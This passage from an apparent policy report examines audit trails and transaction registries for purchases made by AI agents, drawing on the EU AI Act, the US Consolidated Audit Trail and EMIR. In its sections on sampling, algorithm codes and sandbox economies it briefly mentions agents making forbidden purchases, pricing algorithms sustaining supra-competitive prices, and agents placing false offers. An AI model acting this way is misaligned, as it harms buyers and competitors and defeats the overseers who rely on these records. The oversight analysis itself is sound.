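Two other drafts focus on the form of the record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires every entry to include the agent's identity, the type of action and the outcome, among other fields. Hashes link the entries, and signatures are optional. Linking alone gives weak protection, because a firm that holds the only copy can change an old entry and recalculate every later hash. To detect such a change, someone outside the firm has to hold at least one earlier hash. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) adds a package of records for regulators to inspect.

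### Signed purchase mandates

The version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google introduced in September 2025 records a user's authority in digital documents called mandates, which the user signs. If the user will be away when the agent buys, an intent mandate sets out what the agent may look for and under what limits. If the user is present, a cart mandate covers the exact items and price, and the merchant signs the cart too. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

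A cart mandate is strong evidence of the offer and the acceptance, because each side holds the other's signature. An intent mandate is weaker evidence. If the adviser signs "buy the data needed to value these companies, up to $5", people can still disagree about whether a weather forecast was needed. Neither kind of mandate proves delivery. The adviser's signature shows only that someone used its key, so the adviser would need its own record of which employees could use that key.

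Firms could record mandates in tamper-evident logs. *The Agent Record* lists AP2 and x402 among standards that handle payments but do not protect an agent's history from later changes. If a firm logged each mandate when the user signed it, an outsider could check that the firm had not produced the mandate after a dispute began.

| Proposal | Who vouches for the record | What it covers best | Main gap for purchases |
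|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The company running the agent, and sellers | Requests and results | No common format |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Every participant | Instructions, delegation and actions | A participant can refuse to record |
| *The Agent Record* | The registry and witnesses | Whether entries have changed | Unreported or false entries |
| Hood | The platform | The agent's status | Purchases are not required entries |
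| AP2 mandates | The user and the merchant | Authority and agreed terms | Delivery |

### Where the trail breaks between firms

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled, and wants to know whom to ask for a refund.

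Suppose an AI company runs the traveller's agent and all three firms keep honest logs.

| Firm | What its log shows | Its own reference |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | The traveller asks for the cheapest ticket, and the agent passes this on to the agency | Task 81 |
| Booking agency | The AI company's agent asks for the cheapest ticket, and the agency's agent asks the airline for the first free seat | Order 5519 |
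| Airline | The agency's agent buys a business-class ticket | Booking QX7 |

An investigator who compares the logs can see that the agency's agent changed the request. But no log records that task 81, order 5519 and booking QX7 are the same job. If the agency handles thousands of orders for the AI company's customers, the investigator would have to match the entries by time and route, and might match the wrong ones.

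Kühlewind and Birkholz would attach one trace identifier to the traveller's request and include it in every later request. Each record would also point to the event that led to it. An investigator could then collect the records from all three firms and put them in order. A statistician could use the same identifier to see that the three logs describe one ticket.

Each program in the chain has to pass on the identifier. Sometimes one program signs in to another with an API key, a password for software that a whole company may share. If the agency signs in to the airline's system this way, the airline would know only that the request came from the agency. Sweeney (2026), an engineer replying to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on chains that include such a step. The agency might also remove the identifier on purpose, to stop the airline from learning where its customers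 come from.

Some purchases do not belong to a single chain. A research firm's agent might buy one share price and use it in reports for 50 clients. The sample records in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft each point to one earlier event, which suits a plane ticket better than shared data. The firm could list all 50 requests, but would then have to decide how to divide the cost among them.

Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their design does not help if a seller refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. The two firms that bill each other in the earlier example could produce a full set of matching records for data that neither needed.

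### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires automatic logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Suppliers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. AAIF notes that organisations using the systems generally have the same duty.

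None of this applies yet. An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports, and postponed the high-risk rules. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

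Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Most ordinary purchasing agents will fall outside these rules. The Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission says an agent faces the high-risk requirements only if it qualifies as a high-risk system. Buying things does not by itself make an agent high-risk. The investment adviser's agent, which values listed companies, would not normally qualify, and neither would one that orders groceries.

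A lender's agent might have to keep logs under the EU AI Act, because Annex III covers systems meant to assess people's creditworthiness (DLA Piper, 2026). If the agent buys a credit report and uses it to judge a loan applicant, the lender needs logs because of the judgement, even though the purchase looks like any other. The lender probably could not avoid this by using separate agents for the purchase and the judgement. According to Enzai, which sells AI compliance software, the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system.

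Even then, the EU AI Act does not require an audit trail of purchases. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. A lender's log could perhaps satisfy the article without recording what the credit report cost. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* takes a stricter view, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when failures arise from poor delegation or poor human oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises suppliers to start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, which would include its purchases.

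Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or any other protection against tampering, although Hood writes that it requires records with "cryptographically verifiable provenance". Official technical standards might add such detail, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard had come out, on quality management.

Six months is also too short for some annual reporting. A US firm that deleted its logs after six months could not have used them to report its January 2025 purchases in the annual survey that opened in March 2026. Other laws may require longer or fuller records. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention US rules on company accounts and EU rules on payments, under which firms are expected to show who authorised a transaction.

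### What a full trail costs and exposes

Storing the records would probably be cheap. If each of the adviser's 80,000 yearly entries took a kilobyte, a year's log would take up 80 megabytes, about as much as 20 phone photos. Keeping all the text that the agent sent to AI models would take far more space, but still not much for a business. Chan and colleagues discuss costs only in general terms, and mention the resources and expertise needed to analyse detailed logs. Firms would also have to agree on formats and protect their signing keys, which may be harder for a small data vendor than for a cloud company.

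The larger drawback may be the loss of secrecy. The adviser's agent is asking what two listed companies are worth together. Anyone who read its log might conclude that a client was planning a merger, and could trade on that before the announcement. A household's log could reveal an illness or a search for a divorce lawyer.

Audit records can reveal information even when their content is hidden. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared trace identifier can show other firms how large a job is and who took part earlier. A public receipt reveals when something happened, even if the log holds only a hash. An outsider can also guess a short entry from its hash. If they know that the agent bought the price of one of 5,000 companies, they can hash all 5,000 possible entries and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

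A firm can keep its records on its own computers and put only their hashes in the shared log. When a regulator asks about a purchase, the firm hands over the record and the regulator checks it against the hash. The firm can also delete personal data later without breaking the log, though the remaining hash then proves very little. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the trace identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or replacing the list of earlier participants with a code when a request leaves a company. Someone would have to keep the key to that code for as long as a dispute might arise.

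Chan and colleagues suggest varying how much detail people can see and how many records they can open. A statistician could receive totals by product, while a competition authority with a good reason could see named records for one morning. Neither would be possible if the company running the agent had promised not to keep logs. Some model providers made that promise to business customers as early as 2024, though Google could still keep logs for 72 hours under its version.

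### Logging only some purchases

Recording less is another way to limit the exposure. Chan and colleagues mention logging only significant actions, or only a sample. A price threshold would work poorly for agents because their purchases are so small. A rule that covered only purchases above $1 would miss all 20,000 of the adviser's. A threshold based on the yearly total with each seller would catch more, but like Belgium's customer lists, it would miss small amounts spread across many sellers.

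Random sampling works much better for statisticians. Suppose the adviser keeps full records of 1% of its purchases, or 200 a year, and a third of all its purchases are share prices. The share estimated from the sample would usually fall between 27% and 40%. The errors would largely cancel out across a thousand firms.

For an overseer, the same sample has a 99% chance of missing any particular purchase, but it is more likely to catch repeated misconduct. If an agent made 100 forbidden purchases, the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. With 300, the chance would be about 95%. The overseer would then know that something was wrong but would have full records of only a few cases.

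The firm must not be able to predict which purchases it will have to show. It could enter a hash of every purchase in a shared log, keep the full records for a set period, and let an auditor choose the sample afterwards. If the firm altered a chosen record, the record would no longer match its hash in the log, and the auditor would see the contents of only 200 purchases. But the firm would have to store all 20,000 records until the auditor had chosen, and an overseer with the legal right could still demand the rest.

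## Central transaction registries and who may read them

A transaction registry collects full records before anyone asks for them, whereas most audit trails leave them with firms until someone does. The law requires the parties to report individual transactions in a set format, and one custodian holds the reports.

Several kinds of record meet only part of this definition. A public ledger records every payment in one format, but no law obliges anyone to use it. Belgium's customer lists are compulsory, but they show yearly totals rather than individual sales. US brokers must supply details of share trades in a standard format called "blue sheets", but only when a regulator asks, so there is no central store.

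Financial markets have several full transaction registries. These are the closest test of a registry for AI agents' purchases, because machines already trade in these markets faster than anyone can follow.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and some shares sold for a penny. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission for futures, took almost five months to publish their explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

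They found that one investment company had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures on a share index. The program set its pace by the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together ended up with only about 200 more. The extra volume made the program sell faster. The futures stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

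Like the two firms that bill each other for data, the trading firms produced a large gross total and very little net change. A large gross total does no harm to GDP, but here it made the fall worse because a program set its pace by that total. An agent that chose sellers by their number of x402 payments could make a similar mistake.

The explanation took so long partly because nobody had a combined record. US shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, and each kept its own data. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining these records was slow and error-prone, and some had no common field to link them. Blue sheets list only completed trades, so they omit orders that a trader places and then cancels to mislead others, a practice called spoofing. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London with spoofing the same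 futures on the day of the crash.

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a registry called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It could hardly have drafted such a long rule in 20 days, so the crash probably added urgency to an existing plan.

### What the Consolidated Audit Trail holds

The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was complete, 14 years after the proposal. The CAT covers US shares and listed options but not futures, so on its own it would not show the big sale at the centre of the 2010 crash.

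Exchanges and brokers report every step in the life of an order. Suppose a broker receives an order for 1,000 shares, sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another, and then cancels the 400. Each event has its own reference, and the CAT's operator links them under a single number. The trace identifier that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose for agents has the same purpose, but the CAT's operator does the linking afterwards, on a fixed timetable:

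1. By 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, firms send their reports.
2. By noon, the operator tells them about errors.
3. By 8 a.m. on the second day, regulators can see the raw data.
4. By 8 a.m. on the third day, firms send corrections.
5. By 8 a.m. on the sixth day, regulators can see the corrected and linked data.

That is soon enough for an investigation but far too late to stop a crash that lasts half an hour.

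The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 projected 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. Price quotes for options, most of which never lead to a trade, have grown especially fast, from about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The SEC originally estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year. The initial budget for 2025 was $248 million. The exchanges cut it to $188 million after the SEC relaxed rules on storage and processing, and the budget for 2026 is $156 million. Spread over 154 trillion events, that is about a dollar per million events. At that rate, storing the investment adviser's 80,000 log entries a year would cost 8 cents. This excludes what firms spend preparing their reports. A registry with far fewer events would also cost much more per event, because someone has to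 build and protect it whatever the volume.

### Disputes over money and names

The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, jointly own the CAT. In July 2025 a federal court struck down their plan for sharing its costs with brokers, after a suit by the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group (Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025)). In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that splits the costs equally among the CAT's owners, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers. The new plan allows no charges to brokers after March 2028, and opponents have challenged it in court.

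On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT from 29 exchanges and associations and paying for it with money from Congress, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027, as Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, whose members help pay for the CAT, had argued for this change in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The campaign group Better Markets wants the SEC to secure the money before it takes control, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026).

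The other dispute is about personal data. The original plan would have collected investors' Social Security numbers, birth dates and account numbers. The SEC dropped these in 2020 and, in January 2026, allowed the exchanges to delete the names, addresses and birth years already in the system. The American Securities Association, a trade group, argues that collecting such data violated Americans' constitutional right to privacy.

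Regulators now see each customer under a pseudonym. The broker turns the customer's Social Security number into a code, and a separate part of the CAT turns that code into the pseudonym. This lets regulators follow one customer across several brokers without knowing who it is. It works less well for foreign customers, who may show different brokers different documents and end up with several pseudonyms.

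To learn a customer's name, regulators have to ask the broker, usually through the blue-sheet system, and brokers have 10 business days to answer. Taking names out of the central store therefore moved some of the risk to the brokers' answers. According to one comment to the SEC, a single blue-sheet answer can contain tens or even hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers.

A registry of agents' purchases could use this kind of pseudonym, rather than a pairwise one, to add up one principal's purchases across sellers.

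### When both sides must report

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Under a European Union law known as EMIR, each party to a derivative must report it by the end of the next business day, or pay someone to do it. The reports go to companies called trade repositories, which check them and pass them to the authorities. If one party fails to report, the other party's report can reveal the omission.

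According to the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), about 184,000 parties reported in 2025, and the repositories received 13.8 billion reports of new contracts, changes and other events. National regulators looked at the data almost daily during the 2022–2023 energy crisis to see how it was affecting derivatives markets.

The two reports on a contract must first be paired, or recognised as describing the same contract. They match if their details also agree. Soon after reporting began in 2014, only 40% of reported swaps matched properly, according to Risk.net's *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. Around the start of 2021, about 47% of open derivatives had no partner report, according to ESMA estimates reported by the trade publication A-Team Insight. The unpaired share of reports fell from about 30%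 in mid-2024 to 10–12% at the end of 2025.

ESMA credits much of the recent improvement to a standard file format introduced in 2024. Regulators also followed up 228 reporting problems at 86 firms. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half in 149 of the 228 cases, though some of those firms might have improved anyway as they got used to the new format. Getting the details in the two parties' reports to match is harder than pairing the reports. For loans of securities, which both parties must also report, ESMA finds that mismatched details remain common.

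Even a 10% failure rate in pairing reports would matter to a statistician. Suppose agents make 100 purchases of $3 each and both sides report all of them, but wrong reference numbers prevent the reports on 10 purchases from pairing, leaving 90 pairs and 20 single reports. Total spending will be 10% too high if the statistician counts each single report as a purchase, for 110 in all, and 10% too low if the single reports are ignored. For payments on a public ledger, both sides could use the ledger's reference, which should make pairing much easier.

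When two firms report different numbers of trades with each other, an overseer such as ESMA cannot tell from the reports which firm is wrong, and often has to ask both. If the firms are in different countries, two national authorities may have to get involved.

Double reporting is also expensive for firms. ESMA has been studying ways to simplify reporting, including a "report once" principle under which firms would not send the same facts under several laws. It planned to publish its conclusions in 2026.

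### Marking a decision as an algorithm's

EU rules on trading in shares, bonds and other instruments come closest to a working model for marking purchases made by agents. Investment firms send regulators a report on each transaction, and ESMA counted 9.2 billion of these in 2025. One field identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to make the trade, and another identifies the one that decided how to carry it out. The firm enters an identity code for a person, or a code that it has assigned to an algorithm and may not reuse for a different one. Trading venues keep the same details for orders, including orders that never lead to a trade.

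The two fields would suit agents' purchases. If the adviser tells its agent to buy a certain share price from a certain vendor, a person made the decision and the agent only carried it out. If the adviser asks what two companies are worth and the agent chooses which data to buy, the agent made both decisions. Sellers often cannot tell which purchases software chose, but a statistician could use the first field to add them up.

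Some cases would be harder to mark. An AI company may update the model behind the adviser's agent overnight, so the same program starts to choose different suppliers. The EU rule ties the code to a set of program code or a trading strategy, neither of which has obviously changed here. A useful rule for agents would probably also have to cover the model's version.

A person who gives an agent a budget shares the spending decisions with it. When several people or algorithms contribute to a trade, EU firms use preset criteria to decide which one was mainly responsible. This keeps the record simple, but a firm could write criteria that nearly always assign the main responsibility to the software.

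Each firm also assigns its own codes, so if the adviser and a rival use the same company's agent, a regulator cannot tell from the codes that the software is the same. This could matter to a competition authority. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments and evidence from real markets in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also suggest that a company could sell competing firms agents that are good at this. An authority looking for such a company would need the software to have the same code at every firm.

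The EU fields cover only decisions made within the investment firm. If a client's own algorithm decides to buy shares, the firm does not enter a code for it. A similar rule for agents' purchases would miss most of them if it applied only to payment companies.

### What would carry over to agents

| | US share trading | EU derivatives | Agents' purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would report | Exchanges and their member brokers | About 184,000 parties | Anyone with a server or a wallet |
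| Hold over them | Licences and membership rules | A legal duty, plus licences for financial firms | Mostly ordinary business law |
| Product names | Standard symbols | International product codes | No agreed codes |
| How reports join up | Operator links each order's events | Both sides use one reference | Ledger reference, if payment is on a ledger |

EU derivatives are the better comparison. Many of the parties are ordinary companies, and many contracts are made to order, so regulators had to agree on a product code for contracts without one. Statisticians could similarly agree on broad codes for AI output, data and computing time, since a separate code for every answer an AI model can sell would be useless.

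The lack of licences is harder to overcome. A broker that repeatedly fails to report can lose its licence to trade. A programmer who sells weather forecasts for a cent each needs no licence and may not know about a reporting duty, and pursuing the programmer would cost a regulator far more than the forecasts are worth.

EMIR has the same gap as the national accounts because it excludes dealings within one legal entity and exempts some dealings between companies in the same group.

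### Reporting less

Exempting small buyers would reduce the burden, but US rules on large traders show why this is difficult. People who trade at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day must register with the SEC, and brokers must watch for customers who should have registered. An industry group told the SEC that this monitoring is ineffective because a broker cannot see a customer's trades at other brokers. A customer who splits trades among four brokers may look small to each of them.

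An agent can split its spending among hundreds of sellers. If a registry covered buyers that spent more than $10,000 a year, an agent making three-cent purchases would reach the limit after about 333,000 of them, and each seller might see too few to notice. If the agent used only one wallet company, that company would be more likely than any seller to notice.

A threshold based on the number of payments would work better for identifying sellers. Since 2024, EU payment companies have had to report cross-border payments to tax authorities when the same payee receives more than 25 in a quarter. A vendor that sells share price data for a cent per quote could pass 25 payments within seconds, while a person selling old furniture abroad would usually stay below that number.

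Payment companies are also easier to regulate than sellers because there are fewer of them. Ling and colleagues used lists that named about 30 facilitators on Base, where Jin and colleagues found more than 84,000 addresses that had received payments. A facilitator can already report both parties' addresses and the amount and time of a payment. To report who the parties are and what the seller supplied, it would have to collect that information, and some sellers would then switch to a facilitator abroad or process payments themselves. Purchases that a cloud company bills by the month would never go through a facilitator.

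Such a registry would also receive the payments that operators make to themselves, which make up most payments on Base. Sending a cent between one's own wallets costs almost nothing, but a legal duty to report might discourage some of these payments because an operator who reported one as a sale could be fined.

Statisticians could work without records of individual purchases if sellers sent them periodic totals. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest that governments ask the companies that run AI models how much their customers use them, by industry and by region. They note that voluntary requests are flexible but may bring answers mainly from companies on good terms with the government. They cite the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses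 to answer surveys, as a model for compulsory requests.

Companies may object that such totals reveal gaps in the market to competitors. That risk is much smaller than with records of single purchases, and statistical agencies already withhold figures that a few firms dominate. Totals would not help an overseer, who would still need something like blue sheets, a system in which firms keep individual records in a standard format and must produce them within a set time when asked. This would cost less than a central registry, but searches would take longer and would fail if a firm had disappeared.

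### Markets designed for oversight

Building a record of transactions into a new market might be easier than adding one to existing trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, considers this possibility. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. People may design such an economy, or it may arise by accident. The more easily events inside it affect the economy outside, the more "permeable" it is.

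Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for a large, accidental and very permeable agent economy. They compare it with high-speed share trading and warn that a crash like that of 2010 could spread from agents' markets to everyone else. They would rather design the markets in advance, with several layers of protection:

- Automatic limits would act inside the market, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person could react.
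- Agents might use a special currency, with some human oversight of exchanges between it and ordinary money.
- Digital credentials would help agents establish whom to trust, and laws would support oversight and accountability.

In their examples, one robot might pay another to do a nearby job, while a third agent sells information about whether the price is fair. A shared ledger could hold proof of how much information the third agent had gathered and traded, so buyers could judge whether its advice was worth paying for. In scientific research, a ledger could record each agent's contribution so that everyone involved receives a share of the reward.

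Other purchases would be hard to describe in any standard format. In another example, two people's assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation, and one pays the other in the agents' currency to give way. The ledger would show a payment, but no ordinary product code covers an agreement to stay somewhere else.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect assistants to negotiate faster and faster to get their users better deals. A registry that included every offer could then grow much faster than the number of purchases, as the CAT did with options quotes, but leaving offers out would miss any agent that used false offers to mislead others.

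A special currency for agents could be very useful to statisticians, even if they saw only conversions between it and ordinary money. Suppose firms B, C and D from the earlier chain trade inside the sandbox, and A pays them from outside. A changes $6 into the agents' currency and pays B, B pays C $3, and C pays D $1. If each firm then cashes out what it has left, B receives $3, C $2 and D $1. Each amount equals the firm's value added, provided the firm buys nothing outside the sandbox. The $3 and $1 payments between the firms would appear only in the sandbox's own records.

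The design depends on agents keeping their transactions inside the agent economy. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single company or government controls how permeable the boundary with the wider economy becomes, and that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless. Agents' trade today is barely separated from the wider economy, since x402 buyers nearly always pay in tokens worth a dollar each.

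### Why statisticians promise secrecy

Many supervisors, central banks and similar bodies can read EMIR data, but each sees only what its duties require. ESMA can see every transaction, while the EU's energy regulator sees only derivatives on energy and emission allowances. A statistical office is harder to add because of the promises it makes to firms that answer its surveys.

The sixth of the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, requires data on individual people and companies to be "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". This helps keep the totals accurate, because a firm that expects the tax office to read its answers has a reason to change them.

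In the United States, Title 13 of the federal code makes this principle law for the Census Bureau. Staff may not use a firm's answers for anything but statistics, publish them in a way that identifies the firm, or show them to outsiders. Anyone who wrongly discloses them can go to prison for up to five years.

In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled that this protection covered only the copies of census forms held by the Census Bureau. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, could therefore demand the St. Regis Paper Company's own file copies. Congress changed the law the following year to protect firms' copies as well.

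So if the investment adviser reports its spending on AI in a Census Bureau survey, a competition authority cannot obtain the form from the adviser or the Bureau. It can still demand the underlying invoices and logs, because Title 13 does not protect ordinary business records.

A supervisor could not work under such a rule. If a regulator finds that two firms' agents coordinated their prices, it has to be able to name the firms, question them and show the records to a court. The operator of a single registry therefore cannot promise firms that their reports will be used only for statistics and also let a supervisor use those reports against them. Giving statisticians and supervisors separate passwords would not solve this, because firms would know that a supervisor could see what they reported.

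### Sending data one way

The UN principles offer a solution. The fifth allows statisticians to use administrative records, which authorities collect for their own purposes, and the sixth stops statisticians from passing individual data back. Individual data can therefore move from a supervisor to a statistical office but not back. The US tax office, for example, gives the Census Bureau information from business tax returns. This does the firms little harm, since the tax office already had the information and could act on it.

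| Arrangement | Supervisor sees | Statistician sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical office holds the registry | Published totals | Every purchase | Nobody can use it to act against a firm |
| Supervisor holds it and sends totals | Every purchase | Totals in the supervisor's categories | Statisticians cannot reclassify purchases or remove double counting |
| Supervisor holds it and sends records one way | Every purchase | Every purchase, with or without names | Statisticians cannot report a named firm's errors |
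| Each runs its own collection | Its own reports | Its own reports | Firms report twice |

One-way transfer of records from the supervisor to the statistician looks best for agents' purchases. Firms would report once, and statisticians could classify each payment themselves as an input, an investment or household consumption. The supervisor could replace each firm's name with a pseudonym and an industry code before sending the records, much as Vocalink removes identities from British bank payments. The statistician could then no longer check a firm's registry entries against its survey answers, unless both used the same pseudonym.

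The law has to permit the transfer. The CAT's rules restrict the use of its data to surveillance and other regulatory work. Regulators may use the data for their own economic analysis, but BEA is not a securities regulator and would probably need a rule change to use them to estimate GDP.

Statisticians would also depend on a supervisor's choices. Under amendments that the SEC approved in 2026, the exchanges may delete CAT data after three years. If a purchase registry did the same, a statistical office could reclassify older purchases only if it had kept its own copy. If the supervisor raised the reporting threshold to save firms money, recorded purchases would fall even if agents were buying more.

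Suppose the statistical office compares the registry with its survey and finds that the adviser reported $600 of purchases in the survey but only $200 to the supervisor. The ban on passing data back prevents the office from telling the supervisor about the adviser. The office could say that the registry seems to miss two-thirds of purchases by financial advisers, but only if the group includes enough other firms to hide the adviser's identity.
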